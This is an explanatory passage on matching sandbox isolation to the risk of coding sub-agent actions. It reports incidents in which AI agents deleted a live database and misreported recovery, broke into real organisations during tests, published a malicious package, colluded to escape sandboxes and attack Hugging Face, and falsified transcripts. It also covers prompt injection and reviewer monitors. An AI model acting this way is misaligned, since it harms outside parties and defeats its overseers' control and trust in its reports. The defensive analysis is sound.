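Messaging therefore works well for sharing news but poorly for confirming that a refund or deployment happened. A parent that messages a cloud session can't receive an answer directly, although it can check GitHub for new commits. Claude can also ask another session to notify it when that session becomes idle, but only if both are on the same machine.

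Messages to another machine, like messages to a sub-agent, can't approve a permission prompt. Claude Code also tells the receiving agent not to change its settings at another session's request. A message could still contain something private, such as a password the sender found in a file. Users can set `isolatePeerMachines` to require their approval before any message leaves the computer, even when the session skips other prompts.

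These features connect only Claude Code sessions. A shared protocol can connect agents from different companies by defining how one program starts another and reads its replies. Barbaste and colleagues found that six of the eleven harnesses they studied support ACP, the Agent Client Protocol, which developers first used to connect code editors to agents. OpenHands, an open-source harness, now uses it to run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably. Developers who connect agents this way still need idempotency keys for payments and deployments, because a shared message format doesn't make repeated requests safe.

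## Incidents in which separation did not prevent harm

Paying a refund twice is a small example of the harm an agent can do to systems outside its workspace. Agents have also deleted a live database, broken into companies' systems and coordinated an attack from sandboxes that were supposed to keep them apart. In each case, the developer had separated some things and left others connected.

### A live database shared with development

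In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

The freeze doesn't seem to have limited what the agent could do. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but it still had direct access to the live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production (the live version of an app). Lemkin hadn't realised this. A worktree or container wouldn't have helped while the agent could still reach that database.

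The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but a backup existed and he recovered it. heise online adds that the app was only a demonstration but used real data, and that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. Most of these details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this unacceptable.

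Replit responded by separating the two databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says that new apps got a development database by default, so users could test changes to database structure without risking live data. Masad also announced better tools for restoring data and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's documentation now says that the agent reads production through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that it can't change. If the web shop worked this way, a faulty migration in subtask (c) would damage only the development database. The replica wouldn't prevent a leak, because the agent could still read customer records.

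### Test machines with an open internet connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the tests.

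Three models reached real organisations:

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. Claude took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real in all four runs, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran a malicious package it had published on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
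| An internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, so the separation protected Anthropic but not the outside organisations. Running an agent on a separate machine with an open connection moves the risk from the owner's files to whatever the machine can reach. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

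The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. But Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real, so a clearer prompt would be less dependable than blocking the connection.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend. That reasonably describes the open connection, but it is a less accurate description of what the models did with it. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then went to great lengths to publish it, which Anthropic says fell short of ideal behavior. Anthropic also sees some hope in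 the newest model's decision to stop, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents can't establish a trend.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It planned to monitor tests more closely, improve its tools for investigating them and check outside providers more rigorously. The review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident in that set, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was investigating Anthropic's incidents in early October.

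### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Also in July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from contacting each other.

Separate workloads at OpenAI shared Artifactory, a service from which they installed software packages. OpenAI's technical report says that many of them used the same credential for it. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other there. Some also reached the internet through Artifactory, which needed access to fetch packages. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads in early July and rebuilt the service, but on 8 July agents found another way to leave messages.

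METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent in effect became a parent agent, although no harness had given it that role. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the parent agent.

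By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared related to cybersecurity tests.

The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its scorer didn't check this.

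The messages also changed what some agents were willing to do. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't authorise this. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Claude Code's rule that one agent can't approve another's permission prompt guards against a similar mistake, but only where the harness asks for permission. Some agents refused to take part, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued without them.

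A developer could leave a similar gap on a much smaller scale. Two sub-agents working on a web shop in separate containers can still exchange text if both can write to the same package cache, database or GitHub repository. They may do so unintentionally, for example if one reads the other's abandoned notes and follows them as instructions.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

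| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff decided that the run didn't need to stop |
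| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought Artifactory down, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

On 5 July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a fault in one service. It closed the routes it knew about, but the agents still shared a service and still had the same difficult tasks. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on these tests.

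When one agent got out of its container and tried to reach the internet, the network rules blocked it, but it then found a way through Artifactory. After the attack, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing network access from the research environment. It also required a microVM for every workload there and removed Artifactory. OpenAI says it is building network controls so that one compromised service can't by itself give an agent internet access.

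OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and testing that includes tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. The complaint also describes an agent that left its sandbox on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.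 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July attack the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found.

METR's account is the main independent evidence, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and METR did not check OpenAI's own report or planned fixes.

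### How these tests differ from everyday coding

Neither set of tests provides a failure rate for ordinary coding agents. In both, models were asked to attack computers, and both companies had turned off safeguards that customers normally get, to measure what the models could do. The main model in the OpenAI tests was an internal one that the company didn't plan to release.

The tasks also encouraged unusual persistence. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of these were impossible. A coding agent can also receive an impossible task, such as fixing a test that depends on a missing file, but its developer can usually step in or change the request.

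OpenAI later tested how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model used ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior in its first three incidents. These are the companies' own findings, but they suggest the risk to someone using a standard coding agent is lower than the incidents imply.

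Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by the 481 million transcripts it searched would also give a misleading rate, because the search included many other kinds of activity and most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The Replit case is closer to everyday coding, but it is one user's experience, and nobody has reported how many similar sessions ended safely.

### Deleting a workspace doesn't undo an action

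If a sub-agent damages files in its own container, the developer can delete the container and start again. Deleting it doesn't reverse anything the sub-agent did elsewhere:

| What the agent did | What remains after deleting its workspace | What someone still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted live customer records | The records are still missing | Restore a backup and recover any changes made since |
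| Published a malicious package | Copies on other people's computers | Remove the package from the registry and help the people who installed it |
| Sent a password to another server | A copy that may still work | Replace the password and check how anyone has used it |
| Emailed incorrect invoices | The emails in customers' inboxes | Send a correction and refund any overpayments |

PyPI removed Claude's package after about an hour, but that couldn't undo what the package had already done on the 15 computers that ran it. Lemkin, by contrast, could restore his data from a backup. When an agent acts outside its environment, someone who had no part in starting it may also have to repair the damage. Hugging Face, for example, had to replace its stolen credentials.

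Anything an agent leaves in a shared service can also affect later agents. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found material from earlier agents in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting the earlier agents' sandboxes wouldn't have removed that material. OpenAI's clean-up included removing 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabling 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages.

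Deleting a workspace too soon can make the harm harder to repair, because the workspace may contain the only record of what the agent did. If the currency-package sub-agent sends test invoices to real customers, the developer should stop it and save its logs before deleting the container. The logs may not be enough on their own, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The email provider's record of sent messages would be better evidence of which customers to contact, provided the sub-agent couldn't edit it.

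## Matching isolation to the risk of an action

Choosing an isolation level for each subtask makes more sense than running every sub-agent in a locked-down virtual machine. The virtual machine would mostly waste time on a simple code search, and it wouldn't help with an action that has to reach a live system, such as a customer refund. The choice should depend on what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much of the harm the level would stop.

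### Six questions about an action

| Question | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Overwriting a scratch file | Emailing incorrect invoices |
| How far does it reach? | One module in the workspace | Every customer's record |
| Does the agent read untrusted material? | The shop's own code | A stranger's README |
| What credentials can it use? | None | A token for the live database |
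| Does anyone else write the same files? | The parent is waiting | The parent is editing the same module |
| Is a human watching? | The developer reads each command | The agent runs overnight |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) combines the first two questions into a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

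*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to differences like these. The researchers took 157 records of agents using tools and changed one feature at a time, such as how many people an action affects or whether anyone can review it first. Twenty models then wrote the agent's next step, and a panel of models judged whether it was safe. When the researchers removed the review before execution, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the same action is more dangerous when nobody can stop it, but the models often didn't become careful enough to compensate.

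Credentials matter even when a task doesn't need them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes "ambient authority", the credentials and permissions that an environment makes available automatically, as a key risk. This access is especially dangerous in combination with untrusted material, such as the malicious README described earlier.

### How current products decide

OpenHands has the model rate the risk of its own actions. According to OpenHands' *Security*, the harness adds a `security_risk` field to every tool that can change something, and the model fills it in as it writes the tool call.

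| Rating | Examples | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | Reading and searching files | Run it |
| MEDIUM | Editing files, calling an API | Run it |
| HIGH | Deleting files, running system commands | Ask the user |
| UNKNOWN | Complex or ambiguous commands | Ask the user |

Users can instead require approval for every action or for none, or lower the threshold to MEDIUM. The ratings depend more on the type of operation than on its consequences, so deleting a scratch file would count as HIGH, while a refund through an API could count as MEDIUM and go ahead without approval. Users can write their own rating policy to correct this.

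OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* also describes checks that look for known dangers without using a model, such as `rm -rf` or a command that downloads and immediately runs a script. If several checks disagree, OpenHands uses the highest risk rating. The checks ignore text beyond 30,000 characters and don't cover tools that a program calls directly through `execute_tool()`. The ratings determine only whether OpenHands asks the user for confirmation, not where the action runs, and OpenHands recommends adding Docker isolation.

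Codex's rules for allowing, forbidding or asking about commands affect isolation, because an allowed command runs outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the strictest rule applies if several match. Codex also splits simple combined commands, so a rule that allows `git add` won't approve `git add . && rm -rf /`.

Anthropic gives narrower guidance on worktrees in Claude Code, recommending them when parallel tasks touch the same files. Worktrees help with the rename but don't protect against a malicious package.

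*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a scheme that covers more of the six questions. It has a read-only tier for searching and inspecting code, a tier for editing and testing in an isolated workspace, and a full-access tier for things like credentials, deployments and package publishing. Every full-access action needs human approval. The scheme is easy to remember, but it leaves open whether the isolated workspace should be a worktree, a container or a virtual machine.

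### A formula for choosing a level

One way to compare the levels is to add the cost of setting each one up to the harm it would still allow on average:

```
total for level i = C_i + sum over harms k of (p_k × L_k × s_ik)
```

`C_i` is the cost of setting up level *i*. For each kind of harm *k*, `p_k` is the probability that it would happen without isolation, `L_k` is the loss if it did, and `s_ik` is the share of that harm that level *i* lets through. The best level has the lowest total of setup cost and expected loss.

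Suppose a sub-agent is about to try an unfamiliar package. All the numbers below are invented to show the method, and costs and losses are in minutes of the developer's time:

| Harm | Probability | Loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten files | 0.05 | 60 | 3 |
| Damage elsewhere on the machine | 0.01 | 600 | 6 |
| Damage to an outside service | 0.002 | 6,000 | 12 |

The next table shows the share of each harm that the four levels let through:

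| Level | Set-up cost | Overwritten files | Machine damage | Outside damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Worktree | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 20.3 |
| Container without network or credentials | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **6.2** |
| Remote machine with both | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

For the container, the calculation is 5 + (3 × 0.1) + (6 × 0.05) + (12 × 0.05) = 6.2. The worktree prevents an average loss of 2.7 minutes but takes 2 minutes to set up, so it barely helps. The remote machine protects the laptop completely, but an agent running on it still has the credentials and network connection to damage an outside service. If removing them meant that only 5% of the outside damage got through, the remote machine's total would fall to 8.6.

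If every probability were a hundredth as large, the totals would be about 0.2 for the shared directory, 2.2 for the worktree, 5.0 for the container and 8.1 for the remote machine. The shared directory would then be the best choice, because setting up any other level would add more to the total than it could save.

The set-up time should include any extra time spent running and merging the work. With CAID, giving engineers separate worktrees took longer and cost more than using a single agent. Isolation software can also slow the agent down. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the IsolateGPT system added less than 30% to the running time of most requests tested. A developer who already has a container script might need only one minute instead of five, which would make the container worthwhile at much lower risk.

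The formula's main weakness is that it treats a small chance of disaster like a minor but certain loss. In this example, a 1-in-500 chance of losing 6,000 minutes counts the same as a certain loss of 12, but a small company might not survive leaking its customers' data. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that review and reversibility can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The developer should therefore first rule out any level that allows a harm they couldn't accept, then use the formula to compare the rest.

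### A decision procedure

A developer won't want to fill in two tables before every subtask. These steps should settle most cases:

1. List what the sub-agent will actually do. "Update the currency code" might mean editing one file, or it might mean installing a package and changing a database.
2. Remove any tools, credentials and network access that the task doesn't need. If the sub-agent only has to search trusted code, give it read-only tools and let it work in the parent's directory.
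3. If someone else will be editing the same files, use a worktree. If the two tasks depend closely on each other, do them one after the other instead.
4. If the sub-agent will run unfamiliar code, use a container without valuable credentials or open network access. If the code may be malicious, use a virtual machine. The same limits suit an agent that reads untrusted material, although it may need access to a few approved sites.
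5. Use a remote machine if the work has to continue while the laptop is off, or if the laptop isn't powerful enough. Apply the same limits on credentials and network access there.
6. Separate out any action on a live system. That action needs its own safeguards, because deleting the workspace won't undo it.
7. If nobody will be watching, don't count on permission prompts to catch mistakes. Block dangerous actions in advance.

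If two levels still seem reasonable, rough numbers in the formula can help decide between them.

### The three web-shop subtasks

| | (a) Find calls to `calculate_total` | (b) Rename `price` | (c) Try the currency package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | There is nothing to undo | Yes, with git | Only inside a disposable copy |
| How far could it reach? | The sub-agent's report | The orders module and code that uses it | Anything the package can access |
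| Does it involve untrusted material? | No | No | Yes |
| What credentials does it need? | None | None | None for the trial |
| Does anyone else write the same files? | This could shift line numbers | Yes, if the parent keeps working | No, if it has its own clone |
| Does a human need to watch? | No | When merging | Before any code leaves the container |
| **Level** | Shared directory, read-only tools | Worktree | Container with its own database |

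For the search, the very low probabilities in the earlier example are a reasonable guess, so a shared directory is enough.

For the rename, suppose the parent is editing the orders module at the same time and the chance of overwritten files is 30%. If the other two probabilities are a hundredth of their original values, the totals are 18.2 for the shared directory, 4.0 for the worktree and 6.8 for the container. With these invented figures, the worktree has a lower total than the shared directory once the chance of overwritten files exceeds about 4%.

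If the parent waits, overwriting becomes unlikely, and the sub-agent can instead do the rename in the shared directory after the developer commits any unfinished work. Waiting is also better when the merge would be difficult. If merging took 20 minutes instead of 2, the worktree's total would rise to 22 minutes, more than the shared directory's.

The currency package is the case in the original tables, so the container is the better choice. If the developer had a specific reason to suspect malicious code, they would need to raise their estimates of the probability of harm and the share that gets through the container. A virtual machine could then be worth the extra trouble.

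### Raising the level during a task

A subtask can become riskier after it starts. The developer should reconsider the level if:

- the search sub-agent wants to run a project script to find function names that the code builds at runtime;
- the rename turns out to require changing a database column;
- the currency package needs a live connection to download exchange rates;
- any sub-agent finds text telling it to ignore its instructions, reveal a password or turn off a safeguard.

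Stopping the sub-agent and starting a replacement at the higher level is usually simpler than moving a running one. The replacement should receive a new brief and only the files it needs. If the first sub-agent has read a malicious README, copying its whole conversation would carry the attacker's instructions into the new workspace. The first sub-agent's report could contain them too, so someone should check it before using it in the new brief. The developer should also revoke any credentials the first sub-agent could still use.

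Saving a snapshot before a risky step makes that step easier to reverse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* mentions DeltaBox, which records only what has changed since the previous snapshot and can save or restore an agent's state within milliseconds. But restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again.

A harness can safely tighten limits by itself, but the user should decide whether to loosen them. Otherwise, an attacker could loosen them by getting the agent to claim that a task had become safe. OpenHands follows part of this rule by choosing the highest risk rating, and Codex does so by choosing the strictest matching command rule.

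### Actions that need approval or a dry run

Suppose the trial succeeds and the developer wants to run the new migration on the live database. A container can't make this safe, because the migration is meant to change that database. The same applies to refunding a customer, deploying a new version or emailing invoices.

A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. For the migration, the developer could do this:

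1. Have the sub-agent write the migration to a file and run it on a recent copy of the live database, with customers' details removed.
2. Check which tables and how many rows it changed, and test the shop against the result.
3. Back up the live database and make sure that the backup can be restored.
4. Approve that exact file. A deployment script should then run it, using credentials that the sub-agent never receives.

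The script should refuse to run if the file has changed since the developer approved it. Approving a general request to "run the migration" would let the sub-agent substitute a different version.

For invoices, a dry run could produce the list of recipients and amounts without sending anything. The real run may differ, since customers can place new orders in between. A limit on the number of emails or the total refunded would reduce the damage from a mistake.

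Approval seems more useful when it covers a meaningful decision. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that people read plans more carefully. It doesn't show that they catch more dangers in plans, since many of the rejections may have come from users who wanted a different design. Even with auto mode, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

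### Agents may misjudge their own risk

If an agent chooses its own isolation level, it may confidently misjudge a risky action and run it with too little isolation. There is good evidence that agents misjudge their work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated after finishing its tasks that it had succeeded 77% of the time, but it had actually succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to make their estimates more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models stayed overconfident throughout multi-step tasks, although some became much less overconfident after repeated failures.

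Both papers measured predictions of success rather than of danger. Shang and colleagues studied risk more directly. They found that leading commercial models chose an unsafe action 27–40% of the time when the request had no safe solution, compared with 5–7% when it had one. Models that recognised a risk tended to act more safely, but not always.

An agent's rating is also unreliable if an attacker has misled the agent. If an attacker's README describes sending a password as a routine setup step, the sub-agent may believe it and rate that action LOW. OpenHands' documentation is unclear about how independent its rating is. One page says the analyser uses a separate model, while the architecture page says the acting model supplies the rating without an extra call.

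OpenAI uses a separate reviewer in Codex partly because the main agent has an incentive to get around obstacles to finishing its task. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of selected prompt-injection attacks. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and the researchers warn that people have still managed to mislead the reviewer.

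A separate reviewer is therefore better than self-rating, but it shouldn't replace fixed limits. The agent's own rating can still help if it can only raise the level, because a sub-agent that labels a command HIGH may have noticed something the rules missed.

### The probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows the true probability that a particular package will damage a developer's machine, but a rough estimate is often enough for the formula. In the worked example, the container remains the best choice even if the probabilities are higher than the original guesses, and it stops being the best only if all of them are less than about a quarter of those guesses.

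Trying a low, middle and high estimate of the probability is therefore more useful than arguing over whether it is 0.01 or 0.012. If the same isolation level is best for all three, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. If not, the developer can choose the safer level or run a small test first.

A model's estimate of the probability can also change with the consequences of a mistake, which should affect only the decision. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four models to review 720 software changes, half of which failed their tests. Each model estimated the chance of failure and decided whether to accept the change. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad change was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. With that version, the estimated probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

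Much of that movement was ordinary variation between repeated answers. After allowing for it, the effect was about 2 to 7 points and was clear for three of the four models. With the higher cost in the prompt, every model still made worse decisions than a rule that rejected all the changes. Results improved when the researchers took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and applied the higher cost in code.

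The harness could ask a reviewing model how likely a command is to cause harm, without mentioning the potential losses, and then calculate the isolation level from that estimate and the losses. The user or the company has to supply the losses. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) points out that the same risk can justify different actions when the stakes differ. For example, a 1% chance of failure may be acceptable for a practice database but not for the live one.

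### Blocked work leads people to loosen limits

O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, argues that tests often need local databases and internal services, and that if a sandbox blocks access to these, developers may keep adding exceptions until little isolation remains. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability.

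There is evidence that many people loosen limits, but not that blocked services are the main reason. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with `python`. *SideKernel* (2026) says most users of coding agents don't run a sandbox, but describes this as anecdotal.

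For ordinary work, a slightly weaker container that the developer keeps using may prevent more harm than a very strict one they turn off after an hour. The developer should provide a test database and a local copy of common packages before the sub-agent needs them. If the sub-agent still needs an exception, a temporary connection to one address is much safer than turning the network back on.

### Frequent prompts encourage careless approval

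The best evidence on approval fatigue is Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know the study was measuring their response. Only 13.6% of them rejected the command, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

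The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. Still, 13.6% is low enough that a developer shouldn't treat frequent prompts as a strong safeguard.

The formula can show how much difference approval might make. Suppose the currency trial ran in the shared directory, and prompts caught 13.6% of the machine and outside damage but none of the overwritten files. The total would fall only from 21 to about 18.6, not counting the time spent answering prompts. If a classifier instead caught 89% of that same damage, the total would be about 5, slightly better than the container's 6.2.

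That comparison probably overstates how well the classifier would work. The commands in the study were obviously dangerous, whereas `pip install` looks normal even when the package is malicious. If the classifier prevented only half the damage, the total would be 12. Using it with the container would be safer, because the container would limit the damage from anything the classifier missed.

A sandbox can make human approval more useful by reducing how often people have to give it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer handled the other 720 and stopped to ask a person only three times.

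### Has anyone tested risk-scaled isolation?

No published trial seems to compare adjusting isolation to risk with using one fixed level. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) mentions research on "dynamic containment", which changes the isolation level as an agent's behaviour changes. Work on related systems offers only indirect evidence.

Meta's RADAR varies code review, rather than isolation, according to risk. According to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), it reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. But RADAR presumably let through the safest changes, which would have caused fewer incidents anyway, so the result suggests that software can identify many low-risk changes, not that automatic review is fifty times safer.

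*Airlock* (2026) is closer to raising the isolation level during a task. It tests ways to contain part of a running multi-agent job after an alert, including a targeted cut and a full quarantine. In one experiment, its built-in detectors flagged the problem in 35 of 36 runs. But a run counts as clean if no contaminated action reaches a protected system after the alert, so a clean run may still include harm from before it.

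A direct trial would give agents the same coding tasks in a shared directory, in a container and under a rule that chooses the isolation level. Some tasks would include hidden dangers, such as a malicious README or a migration aimed at the wrong database. The researchers would need to measure harm, completed work, set-up time and how often users turned the protection off.
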